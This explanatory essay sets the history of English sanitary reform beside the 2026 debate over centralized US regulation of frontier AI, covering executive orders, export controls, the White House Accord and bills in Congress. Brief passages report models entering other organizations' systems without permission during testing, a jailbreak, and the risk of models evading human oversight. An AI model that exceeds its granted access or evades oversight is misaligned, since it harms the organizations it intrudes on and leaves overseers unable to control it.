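# Expert-led sanitary reform as a precedent for centralized AI safety regulation

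## What English sanitary reform was

Sanitary reform was the nineteenth-century movement to prevent disease through sewers, clean water, refuse removal and inspection. In England it led to the Public Health Act 1848, which created the General Board of Health, a central authority in London that tried to bring towns up to a common technical standard. The movement's leaders were officials, engineers and physicians, headed by the civil servant Edwin Chadwick (1800–1890). Much of what they started lasted, but the Board lost its leaders in 1854 and closed in 1858. The episode offers a precedent for considering whether national governments should set safety rules for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) through a central body of experts.

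### Death rates, cholera and foul air

Drainage in England's towns did not keep pace with their growth. *Mortality, migration and epidemiological change in English cities, 1600-1870* reports that the urban population rose from 4.2 to 14.0 million between about 1820 and 1870, and that national life expectancy stopped rising over roughly the same years. Death rates were also far higher in towns than in the countryside. In 1841 one person in 46 died in England as a whole, or about 22 per 1,000. *First and Second Reports of the Commissioners for Enquiring into the State*, a contemporary review of the government's inquiry into towns, gives the yearly figure as one in 37 for London (27 per 1,000), one in 33 for Sheffield (30), one in 30 for Manchester (34) and one in 29 for Liverpool (35).

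It is less certain whether the towns were getting worse. The historians Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney argued that urban life expectancy fell sharply in the 1830s and 1840s. *Nineteenth‐century mortality trends*, a reply to them, uses their method and finds no dramatic drop. *Urbanization and mortality in Britain, c. 1800–50* finds that deaths of children aged one to four rose in the 1830s in most kinds of settlement, not just in industrial towns. No comparable figures for large towns exist before 1838, so the reformers could see that Liverpool was deadly but couldn't tell whether it had become deadlier.

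Cholera made sanitary reform urgent in a way that ordinary fevers had not. It entered England through the port of Sunderland in October 1831. *Eradicating the germs of pauperism* (Bastos, 2024) puts its toll on a par with those of smallpox, typhus or tuberculosis, but people were used to those diseases. Cholera was new, could kill within twelve hours of the first symptoms and hit the poorest streets hardest. The government convened a board of physicians to advise it, and about 1,200 local boards formed to carry out the response. In December 1832, after the epidemic ended, the government disbanded the central board, and the local boards' emergency powers lapsed. Cholera returned in 1848 and killed more than 54,000 people in England in a little over fifteen months.

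Most of the reformers explained all this by miasma theory, the belief that foul air from decaying matter causes disease. In 1838 two physicians, Neil Arnott and James Kay, worked out what the theory implied for London: lined sewers connected to houses, plentiful water, street sweepers, wider streets to let air through, the removal of graveyards and slaughterhouses from busy districts, and less crowding in cheap inns. Nearly all of this was work for builders or engineers. Fee and Brown's *The Public Health Act of 1848* quotes Chadwick's conclusion that "aid must be sought from the science of the civil engineer", because the physician's work is done once he has pointed out the disease and relieved its victims. The theory was wrong about the cause, since cholera spreads mainly through water contaminated by sewage, but it directed attention to filth, much of which was dangerous.

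### What Chadwick measured and proposed

Chadwick came to public health through poor relief. He was secretary to the Poor Law Commission, which ran the workhouse system Parliament had created in 1834. Sickness cost that system money because when a labourer died of fever, his widow and children often needed relief. In August 1839 the House of Lords asked for an inquiry into whether the causes of disease that Arnott, Kay and a third physician, Thomas Southwood Smith, had found in London also prevailed elsewhere in England and Wales. The Commission sent questions to its assistant commissioners, the local boards that administered relief and the boards' medical officers, and gave Chadwick the replies to summarize.

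Chadwick's most striking evidence, in *Report to Her Majesty's Principal Secretary of State For the Home Department* (1842), was a district-by-district comparison of the average age at death of three classes and their families.

| District | Gentry and professional people | Tradesmen (in Rutland, also farmers) | Labourers and mechanics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rutland (a farming county) | 52 | 41 | 38 |
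| Leeds | 44 | 27 | 19 |
| Manchester | 38 | 20 | 17 |
| Bethnal Green (east London) | 45 | 26 | 16 |
| Liverpool | 35 | 22 | 15 |

Labourers' families in Rutland had the same average age at death as the gentry of Manchester, although wages in Lancashire were about double those in Rutland. Chadwick inferred that good wages did not protect people from epidemics and that their surroundings caused most of the deaths, so he recommended drains and said little about pay.

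Average age at death was a poor measure because it equals life expectancy only in a stationary population, where births balance deaths and nobody moves in or out. A growing population contains many children, so children make up a larger share of the dead, and the average falls even if nobody's chances of survival have worsened. The Registrar-General, the official in charge of recording births and deaths, calculated both figures for England in 1841 and found a life expectancy of 41 years but a mean age at death of 29. Hanley (2002) points out in *Edwin Chadwick and the Poverty of Statistics* that Chadwick nevertheless called his average the "chance of life".

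Chadwick made a similar mistake with his most shocking number. He wrote that more than 57 per cent of children born to Manchester's labouring classes died before the age of five, but his table lists 2,649 deaths under five among 4,629 deaths at all ages, which is a share of deaths, not births. Migration also skewed the Rutland comparison. One of his witnesses told him that young people left the county for the factories, and that this probably raised the average age at death there slightly.

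The direction of his finding still holds, because population growth lowers the crude death rate (one person in 46 died in 1841, but one in 41 would have died in a stationary population), yet the fast-growing towns had much higher death rates than the country as a whole.

Chadwick proposed a single connected system as the remedy. Piped water would carry refuse out of the houses through improved drains, at a twentieth or a thirtieth of the cost of carting it away, and farmers beyond the town could use the sewage as manure. Qualified engineers would design the works to follow the natural drainage of the land, regardless of parish boundaries, and towns would spread the cost over the years in which people benefited. Each district would have a medical officer with no private practice to distract him. Chadwick thought this system could add at least 13 years to the lives of the labouring classes,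 and that the works would more than pay for themselves by reducing sickness and early death.

The report circulated widely, though accounts differ on how widely. The surgeon John Simon, who had spent some two decades as a government medical officer, repeats a rumour in his 1890 history, *English Sanitary Institutions*, that nearly 10,000 copies were sold or given away. Bastos says it sold more than 100,000.

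### The machinery of the 1848 Act

A royal commission examined the same questions between 1843 and 1845. It studied fifty towns with a combined population of more than three million and confirmed Chadwick's case. This is weaker support than it seems, because Chadwick helped to plan the inquiry and told Simon that he had drafted its recommendations. The commissioners wanted the Crown to inspect local works and to make local authorities carry out the law where they did too little. Bills of 1845 and 1847 failed. Opponents of these bills and the one that followed objected above all to "centralisation", the transfer of decisions from local or private bodies to one national authority. Lord Morpeth, the minister in charge, conceded secondary points and finally got an Act through in August 1848, as cholera was moving west across Europe, but the Act did not include the power to force a negligent town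 to act.

Rates were local property taxes, which the occupier of a house or field normally paid in proportion to its annual value. These occupiers, called ratepayers, paid for sewers through their rates. A permissive law lets a local body act but does not oblige it to. Before 1848 a town that wanted powers to drain and pave usually promoted its own private Act of Parliament, at some expense, while towns that did not want these powers did without them.

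The *Public Health Act 1848*, available in full in the Irish Statute Book, created a General Board of three members. Its president was a minister, the First Commissioner of Woods and Forests. The Crown appointed the other two members and could remove them at will. Chadwick took the salaried seat, and Lord Ashley, later Earl of Shaftesbury, took the unpaid one. Southwood Smith joined them within two years as a medical member. Parliament established the Board for five years, and then until the end of the next parliamentary session.

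The Board could intervene in a town after a petition from at least a tenth of the inhabitants who paid the poor rate, and never fewer than thirty people. Without a petition, it could intervene only where registered deaths had averaged more than 23 a year for every 1,000 inhabitants over at least seven years.

For a town of 20,000 people, that works out at 460 deaths a year, or 3,220 over seven years, and the town qualified if it had more. An epidemic could be enough to make it qualify. If the town lost 440 people in each of six ordinary years (22 per 1,000) and 600 in a year of cholera, it would qualify with 3,240 deaths, an average of just under 463 a year. The town would have lost about 435 people a year at the national rate of 1841, too few to qualify, and nearly 700 at Liverpool's rate.

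Either route led first to an inquiry, if the Board wanted one. The Act let the Board send an inspector "if and when they shall think fit". The superintending inspector gave fourteen days' notice, heard anyone who wished to speak, could examine witnesses on oath, and reported on the town's sewers, water, burial grounds and boundaries. The Board then published the report and allowed at least a month for written comments.

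The Queen in Council could then apply the Act by a simple order if the town's ratepayers had petitioned, it had no local sanitary Act, and its boundaries could stay as they were. In all other cases, including every town that qualified on its death rate alone, the Board could only issue a provisional order, which had no force until Parliament confirmed it by statute. Fee and Brown describe the death-rate route as compulsory, and that was the intention, but it depended on the Board choosing to act and Parliament voting to confirm the order.

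Once the Act applied, a local board of health took charge. In a borough, the town council acted as the board. Elsewhere, owners and ratepayers elected it, and their votes increased with the value of their property, so the people who would pay most for a sewer had the most say in whether to build it. Property with a rateable value under £50 carried one vote, and property with a rateable value of £250 or more carried six. A person who both owned and occupied a property could vote in each capacity.

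The local board had to appoint a surveyor, an inspector of nuisances, a clerk and a treasurer, and it could choose to appoint a medical officer. It took over the public sewers and had to build any new ones its district needed. It could levy a special rate for permanent works, spread over up to thirty years, and a general rate for other expenses. It could also borrow on the security of its rates, up to one year's assessable value of the property in the district, if it set money aside each year to clear the debt within thirty years. Spreading the payments in this way put into law Chadwick's idea of matching them to the benefits. No local board could take out a loan without the General Board's consent, and this was the General Board's strongest power over a town.

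### What the Board could not compel

Once a town was under the Act, the Board's powers over it were largely powers to refuse. The Board could withhold consent to a loan or to the dismissal of a surveyor. It could not make a local board borrow, and if a local board failed to build sewers, it could not build them itself and charge the local board. Parliament created a default power of that kind only later. The clause on sewers used the word "shall", but the Board had no means of its own to enforce it.

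Simon admired the legislation but called it "a merely empowering law". He thought the death-rate clause had harmed the Board because it made people resent the Board as coercive, without making towns that received the powers against their will any more likely to use them.

The Act also hardly affected some places and interests. It left out London, which had separate sewer authorities. The Board needed a water company's consent to make any order affecting that company's own Act. The history blogger richardjohnbr notes in *Public health reform 1832-1854* (2010) that the largest provincial towns avoided central interference because they already had private Acts, Leeds from 1842, Manchester from 1844 and Liverpool from 1846.

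By the end of 1853 the Board had brought 182 places under the Act. They held more than two million of the country's roughly 18 million people. Simon takes the figure from the Board's own account; richardjohnbr gives 164 for July of the same year. Coverage was thin in some of the places that needed it most. In industrial Lancashire only 26 townships took up the Act, and in 1858 local boards covered 400,000 of the county's 2.5 million people.

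A town that came under the Act was still far from having sewers. Surveys for new works were under way or complete in 126 places, 70 had plans, and 31 had the Board's approval for combined works of water supply and drainage. The Board had sanctioned £407,000 of borrowing, or about four shillings for each inhabitant. Five years is not long to survey, plan and dig, so these figures are weak evidence that the scheme was failing. The Board had also received applications from 284 places, so at least 102 had asked for the Act and did not yet have it, which does not fit a simple story of an eager central government and reluctant towns.

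### A dated outline, 1834 to 1907

- 1834: The Poor Law Amendment Act puts local poor relief under a central commission, with Chadwick as its secretary.
- 1838: Arnott, Kay and Southwood Smith report on the removable causes of fever in London.
- 1840: Parliament makes smallpox vaccination available free, at local public expense.
- 1842: Chadwick publishes his report on the sanitary condition of the labouring population.
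- 1845: The royal commission on large towns recommends central supervision of local sanitary works.
- 1848: Parliament passes the Public Health Act, and cholera returns.
- 1853: Parliament makes vaccination of infants compulsory.
- 1854: Parliament refuses to continue the General Board in its old form, and Chadwick leaves office.
- 1858: The reconstituted Board closes, and the Privy Council and the Home Office divide its work.
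- 1866: The Sanitary Act gives central government a default power, meaning a power to do a local body's neglected duty and charge it the cost.
- 1871: A new ministry, the Local Government Board, takes over the supervision of local authorities, including their health work.
- 1872: Parliament gives every district in England and Wales a sanitary authority.
- 1875: A second great Public Health Act consolidates the law.
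- 1883: In the United States, the law that gave the National Board of Health its quarantine powers lapses after four years.
- 1885: Opponents of compulsory vaccination hold a mass demonstration in Leicester.
- 1898: Parliament exempts the children of parents who satisfy magistrates that they object on grounds of conscience.
- 1907: Parliament lets parents claim that exemption by a simple declaration.

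### Legitimacy, durability and three readings of the history

Legitimacy is acceptance, by those bound by a rule, that its maker has the right to make it. A ratepayer might resent a sewer rate but accept that the local board he had helped to elect could levy it, while his neighbour might welcome the sewer but deny that the General Board, three men in London, had the right to order one. The petition, the public inquiry and the elected local board all gave people some reason to accept the Act, but they could not settle every doubt about who had the right to decide. Fee and Brown report that the historians Christopher Hamlin and Sally Sheard attributed resistance to real confusion as well as vested interests, because nobody had yet established who should plan, judge or pay for the works.

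Political durability is a regime's capacity to keep its powers and function through changes of government, crises and organised opposition. The General Board had little of it, but the local boards had a good deal. Their number kept growing after the General Board closed and peaked at 721 in 1873.

People can draw three different lessons from this history, depending on how they weigh these facts. The first is that experts at the centre need the power to compel, because local bodies that answer to the people who pay will put off costly works while preventable deaths continue. The second is that localities should decide for themselves, since they know their own circumstances, bear the cost and can make a mistake without spreading it across the country. The third is that the centre should set the standards and local bodies should carry them out under inspection, with the centre able to act in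 place of those that do nothing. In 1890, Simon thought that the legislators and administrators of Chadwick's day had not yet worked out how to find "the happy mean between the too much and the too little" of central interference.

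## Who sets safety rules for frontier AI in late 2026

An Act of Parliament set out what the General Board of Health could order a town to do, and anyone could read it. The United States has no comparable statute for frontier AI. At the end of 2026, its federal government influences which models companies release, and when, through an executive order, export-control law, an unpublished testing framework and promises from six companies. Members of Congress have drafted several bills that would put federal powers into law. California, New York and the European Union already have their own laws.

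### What a central regime would do

"Frontier" is a relative term, so a model can drop out of the category without changing. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the clear American leaders. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI also build such models. People's concerns include misuse, such as help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and malfunction, which at worst could mean that a developer loses control of its model.

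A central regime could do four jobs. It could set standards, such as rules for guarding model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run). It could test models before release by giving them hacking or biology tasks and recording how far they get. It could inspect developers to see whether they follow their announced procedures. And it could block a release, or order a company to withdraw a model already in use.

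A government may hold only some of these powers. If officials can test a model but not block it, the developer can ignore their findings, much as a local board could delay building sewers regardless of what the General Board thought. If officials can block a model but haven't published standards, the developer can't tell in advance what will pass.

### The June 2026 order

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of models' advanced cyber capabilities and to design a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's signals-intelligence service, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Under the framework, a developer can ask whether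 its model counts, give the government access for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" who receive the model early.

The order's 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, so the public would normally wait longer, although accounts of the order often describe the 30 days simply as a period before release. Under an earlier draft, the period would reportedly have been up to 90 days. According to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), the administration pulled that draft on 21 May after Trump reportedly worried that it would put American developers at a disadvantage to Chinese ones.

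The order resembles the permissive laws of the nineteenth century, since it lets developers come forward but does not require them to. Its section on frontier models also disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security, a law and policy forum, argued that Trump had no real choice, because a compulsory scheme would have needed an existing statute, which the order does not invoke, or a new one from Congress. Without either, it argued, the courts would quickly have stopped the scheme.

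The disclaimer means only that the order itself authorizes no licensing. Another clause preserves any authority agencies already have under other laws, so a department with a suitable statute could still act against a model, and one did so within two weeks.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, lists ways the voluntary scheme could miss dangerous models. Major developers might decline to take part, the agencies might define covered models too narrowly, or the review might be too short to find the risks. The order also provided no new funding. The briefing describes a wider shift from AI safety, in the sense of making models act on human values, to security against outside threats such as cyberattacks. Because a model is covered only on the basis of its cyber capabilities, one that could help make a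 biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside the scheme.

An executive order also does not bind the next president. President Joe Biden's order on AI of 30 October 2023 gave agencies some similar tasks, and Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025.

### Two models withdrawn and one delayed

On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's two most advanced models. Fable 5 was the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, described the action as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, but it ended all public access to the models. One likely reason is that a company serving the general public cannot reliably tell which users are foreign. Access returned on 1 July.

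The government acted on a warning from another company. The Next Web (2026) reported that Amazon's chief executive had raised security concerns with the Treasury Secretary. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* adds that the concern was apparently a jailbreak, a way to get a model past its safeguards. The article calls the decision arbitrary because the government used no formal test or agreed threshold of danger, and because export-control law was not meant for this purpose. The timing made matters worse because customers had already begun to use the models.

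OpenAI had planned to release its new model, GPT-5.6, to everyone on 26 June, but at the government's request it began with about 20 partners the government had approved. On 8 July the news site Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. As far as is publicly known, no one ordered OpenAI to wait, but it had just seen a competitor lose two models, and a request from the same government must have been hard to refuse.

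In his Center for American Progress article, Adam Conner concludes that these steps together amount to "de facto" licensing, though no single one of them does. He used the phrase again in October in the legal publication Lawfare, so both articles give one person's view. The Next Web also quotes an unnamed senior AI executive who told Politico that the result was "a de facto European-style licensing regime".

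The label is partly right, because in both cases officials decided when the public could use a model, as a licensing authority does. But an ordinary licence comes with an application, published criteria, a deadline and some right of appeal, and nobody outside the process has seen any of these. Two companies in one month are also a small sample from which to infer a system. Conner acknowledges that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He objects to a president holding such a power alone, without a statute or public rules, particularly a president whose administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over a military contract.

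### The unpublished testing framework

The White House said it had finished the voluntary framework on 1 August, but did not publish it. That month Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, along with the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the scheme. On 1 September it sued four federal bodies, including the Commerce Department and the Treasury, to enforce the request. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) gives the group's side of the case.

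The framework was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered, who had access to it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

The government has a reasonable case for keeping some of this secret. If it published its hacking tests, developers could train models to pass them, and attackers might learn which weaknesses most worried officials. These reasons don't justify withholding the scheme's legal basis or the names of the companies in it. The General Board's inspectors held public inquiries and the Board published their reports, but a developer's competitors, customers and critics have no equivalent.

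Conner argues that, under an unpublished framework, nobody outside the government could check how it chooses trusted partners. He imagines an administration that secretly gives one political party's national committee early access to a powerful model before an election and refuses it to the other. He has no evidence that this has happened.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. The signing followed embarrassing disclosures. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models got into other organizations' systems without permission during testing, and OpenAI and Meta had reported incidents of their own.

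Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that each company should have:

- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them again
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes the problems

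The accord created no legal duties. It left open the possibility that the measures could become law later, but Trump told reporters that it was "morally binding" and that companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, credited the president with getting companies to accept responsibility for safety, while Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the accord only "a start". Amodei signed it and later outlined legislation with much stronger powers.

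On the day of the signing, Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Five days later he announced a "Super Intelligence Force". The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer-protection law, would lead it, Ruberry (2026) reported in *Trump unveils AI task force*. Both are political appointees who run large agencies, and neither agency's main business is testing AI models.

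The accord had no dates until the task force met the companies on 3 December. The White House then announced that each company would form its internal team, hire its external auditor and publish a plan for its technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The commitment on board review is softer. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, each company "will aim to" have its board committee meet by 31 January to review compliance.

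Oddly, a company must hire its auditor a month before it must have the standards that the auditor would check. The auditor could use that month to prepare or to help improve the standards, but it could not yet judge whether the company met them. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies choose and pay the auditors, and the reports go to the companies' own boards.

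### Laws in California, New York and the European Union

States passed frontier AI safety laws before Congress did. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days, and may not punish employees who report catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach but requires incident reports within 72 hours. Illinois also has a frontier safety law. California's Act requires developers to disclose how they manage risk, but it does not give the state power to approve models before release.

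The European Union went further in its AI Act of 2024, which on paper combines written duties for developers with a power to remove a model, a combination Washington lacks. The Act put general-purpose models under the AI Office, part of the European Commission, the Union's executive. As adopted, it lets the Commission demand documents from a developer, evaluate a model itself, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The duties on developers began in August 2025, and the Act set August 2026 as the start of the Commission's enforcement powers.

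Each regime also has to define which models or developers it covers as the technology advances. The European Union presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The American order's test is a model's hacking ability, and a bill in the House of Representatives would use revenue to decide which developers have its main duties. A small company that used little computing power to train an unusually good hacking model could meet the American order's test but neither of the others.

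### What the bills in Congress would change

Two proposals in Congress differ widely on what the federal government may compel. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft on 4 June. The Senate draft is by John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. The terms of the House draft below come from Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The terms of the Senate draft come from Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), which relays a Reuters report based on aides and other people close to the talks.

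| Draft | What the centre could compel | What would happen to state law |
|---|---|---|
| Obernolte–Trahan (June 2026) | Developers with revenue above $500 million would have to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations | A three-year override of laws that specifically regulate the development of models; laws on their use would stand |
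| Senate draft (as reported in September 2026) | Developers would have to design products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, and the government could block certain models it judged unsafe | An override of state AI laws |

The House draft relies on disclosure and fines. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage. A developer would have to explain how it decided whether a model posed such a risk, how it protected the weights, and what it would do after a serious incident. The developer would also have to cover models used only inside the company, including the risk that one could evade human oversight.

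The daily fine would matter much more to smaller developers. A company with revenue of $500 million a year takes in about $1.4 million a day, and the maximum fine would consume nearly three-quarters of that. For a company with revenue of $50 billion a year, the fine would be about 0.7 per cent of daily revenue. The largest developers might find it cheaper to pay the fine for a few weeks than to delay an important model.

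The Senate draft would also give the government the power to stop a release, which would make that calculation irrelevant. A company could challenge the decision in federal court, a protection that no AI-specific law gave developers in June. But in September the negotiators were still discussing how much power to give the government and disagreed over who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to verify and test models. No text was public then, so the reported terms were better evidence of what was being negotiated than of what a future law would say.

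Conner describes two other proposals, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts at some of the same problems. He would give the president temporary power to restrict a model, provided the government disclosed its actions and the courts could review them. Congress could perhaps override them. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, has published her own framework.

### Why preemption divides people who agree on safety

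Preemption means that a national law overrides state laws on the same matter. The Obernolte–Trahan draft would override a California rule requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on labelling AI-made content. Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", with state attorneys general still able to enforce the standards. Roll Call points out that the bill does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. States could help enforce the national rules on developing models, but could not write stricter ones until the override lapsed.

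Two advocates of strong safety rules opposed the draft bill, even though it would have created some. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that it would turn a floor into a ceiling and argued that states had repeatedly acted on technology while Congress stalled. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked its attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but thought it gave too little protection in return for what it took from the states.

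Supporters of preemption are just as mixed. The Senate negotiators would pair it with a power to block models, a power that no California law in force provides. The Trump administration has wanted preemption for nearly the opposite reason, because it favours lighter rules. An executive order of December 2025 told the Commerce Department to list state AI laws that conflicted with this policy, so that a task force could consider challenging them in court, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). The order singled out a Colorado law as "onerous". The Justice Department later joined a lawsuit by xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to another firm, Pillsbury (2026).

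Some supporters care most about having a single set of rules. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), a response to Cantwell's framework from the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that only a preemptive federal statute would spare companies and consumers the cost and confusion of differing state laws. If uniformity were all that mattered, this argument would favour a strict national law over fifty different lenient ones, but few of the people making it would accept a law just because it was uniform.

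However, a national law could keep state laws that are stronger than the federal rules, as House plans from November 2026 propose. This would answer Carson's objection, but developers would still face the patchwork of state laws that Cato wants to end.

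## The case for a central board of experts with power to compel

Edwin Chadwick believed that towns would keep putting off drains and water supplies unless an outside body could make them act. Some people who build frontier AI now argue something similar about their own companies. Both arguments start from the premise that whoever decides on a precaution has to pay for it, while much of the harm from going without it falls on other people.

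Set out in steps, Chadwick's argument was:

1. Preventable disease costs the public more than the works that would prevent it.
2. The landlords, small ratepayers and water companies with influence over a town gain from delay.
3. Few people have the engineering skill to design the works.
4. Water, house drains and sewers work only as one system, so a town that builds them piecemeal wastes its money.
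5. A central body of experts must therefore be able to act where a town will not.

### How Chadwick counted the savings

Kearns (1988) points out in *Private Property and Public Health Reform in England 1830-70* that Chadwick wrote about insurance before he wrote about public health. Insurance gave him a way to put a price on sickness. An unhealthy town was already costing the country money, and drains would reduce that cost.

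Poor relief was part of that bill. Chadwick's 1842 report counted 43,000 widows and 112,000 orphans on relief in England and Wales, and attributed most of the deaths that left them destitute to removable causes. Preventing one of these deaths could save a town years of payments to a family.

The other part was the cost of removing refuse. Chadwick estimated that removing it by water would cost a twentieth or a thirtieth as much as carting it, or between eightpence and a shilling for every pound a town had spent on carts and labourers. The town would also have to pay for the works, but it could spread that cost over many years. Suppose, to use invented figures, that carting cost £1 a year for each house, and that each house's share of the new works was £5, borrowed at 5 per cent and repaid over thirty years. The loan would cost about 6s. 6d. a year and removal by water at most 1s., so the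 town would save at least about 12s. 6d. a year on each house, not counting the value of any lives saved.

This calculation works only where someone was already paying to have waste carted away. In the worst courts, filth often just piled up, so drains would not replace an existing expense, and the case for them depended on how much sickness they would prevent. That was much harder to estimate in 1842, when Chadwick's complete system was still a proposal.

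Most of the savings also went to people who had not paid for the work. A landlord who drained a court would pay for the drains, but every ratepayer in the parish would share the savings in poor relief, and his tenants would get most of the health benefit.

### Why towns delayed

Many tenants could not afford a rent that covered drains and clean water, and many landlords were in debt. Kearns argues that Chadwick therefore presented reform as repairing a failed market. This framing was easier to defend to property owners than an open attack on their rights would have been.

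Rates burdened small owners most, who held much of their wealth in houses and often owned the most dangerous ones. Some slum landlords sat on vestries, the governing bodies of parishes, and ignored the state of their own property. Shareholders in the London water companies sat in Parliament. Water companies had reason to worry about reform, because the 1848 Act allowed a local board to supply water itself if private companies could not do so adequately.

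Islington, then a parish on the edge of London, shows how local control could stall sanitary reform. Its vestry set the rate and kept it too low for expensive sewers. A separate board of trustees tried to make the owners of filthy houses clean them, but magistrates decided that this was the occupiers' duty. In February 1849 the trustees' surveyor warned that the occupiers were too poor to comply, so the parish would end up paying. But a central board would have faced the same magistrates, and Islington most needed a law that clearly made owners responsible.

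Giving more people the vote was another possible remedy. Kearns cites research on Sheffield in which a broader local franchise coincided with a more ambitious sanitary programme. If that was typical, Parliament could have made towns more willing to act without subjecting them to central control. But a broader franchise could also give the vote to more of the small owners who most resented the rates, so it might not have helped everywhere.

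### Why experts, and why at the centre

Engineering was one reason to plan sanitation for a whole town at once. A water closet needs piped water to flush it and a sewer to take the waste away. Piped water without sewers would make a town's cesspools fill faster, and solid waste would settle in sewers that had too little water. One street could not solve this alone, and neither could a parish whose land drained through a neighbouring parish.

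Few engineers could design such a system, so a national body could employ some of the best and send them from town to town. But scarcity alone only justifies offering towns advice, since a town that wanted sewers would presumably welcome a good engineer. The case for compulsion depends on the claim that towns would refuse good advice because the people in charge gained from delay.

Chadwick had already seen a central authority direct local bodies when the Poor Law Commission pressed them to run poor relief uniformly. Bastos finds that the 1834 reform reduced spending. It did so partly by making workhouses so unpleasant that only desperate people would enter them. This is evidence that a central body could change what local bodies did, but weak evidence that the people affected would be better off.

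The 1848 Act gave the General Board of Health much less power to compel towns than Chadwick's argument required. He also complained repeatedly that he lacked money, staff and cooperation from other public bodies. His colleague Lord Ashley told him that "the magistrates are against us". People who shared their view took the Act's poor results as evidence that a central body does badly when it has too little power to meet its responsibilities.

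They may have been right, but a supporter of central power can explain away almost any failure by saying the centre had too little of it. The claim can be tested only when a government gets the missing power, as England's did with the default power of 1866.

### Approval before release

Academics who apply this argument to AI make a case for approval regulation, under which a company may not sell a product, or sometimes even develop it, until a regulator has approved it based on tests. Many countries already regulate aircraft and medicines this way.

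Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, gave three reasons why frontier models were hard to regulate after the fact. Dangerous abilities could appear unexpectedly, developers could not reliably prevent misuse of a model once people had it, and those abilities could spread widely. They proposed safety standards, reporting duties and some means of enforcement, with licensing as one option. Salvador (2024), in *Certified Safe*, proposed a fuller scheme for the largest projects, which would require approval before large-scale training and again before release.

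Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, were more doubtful. They argued that a medicines regulator knows what the product is and roughly what harm to look for, while the boundaries of an AI system and the harm it might do are both unclear.

These papers are now dated in that they were largely forecasts about models that did not yet exist. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who also thought binding rules were premature then, has since changed his mind. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he explains that his company had supported disclosure laws because a detailed statute might have missed the real dangers while imposing pointless duties. He thought the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had settled whether the risks were real.

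The essay proposes rules modelled on those for aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and the government could block its release if the tests revealed an unacceptable risk. That power would cover only cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Amodei concedes that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions. He would therefore let the government either test models itself or authorize private organizations to do so, which would give it access to more of the scarce expertise.

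### The employees' letter

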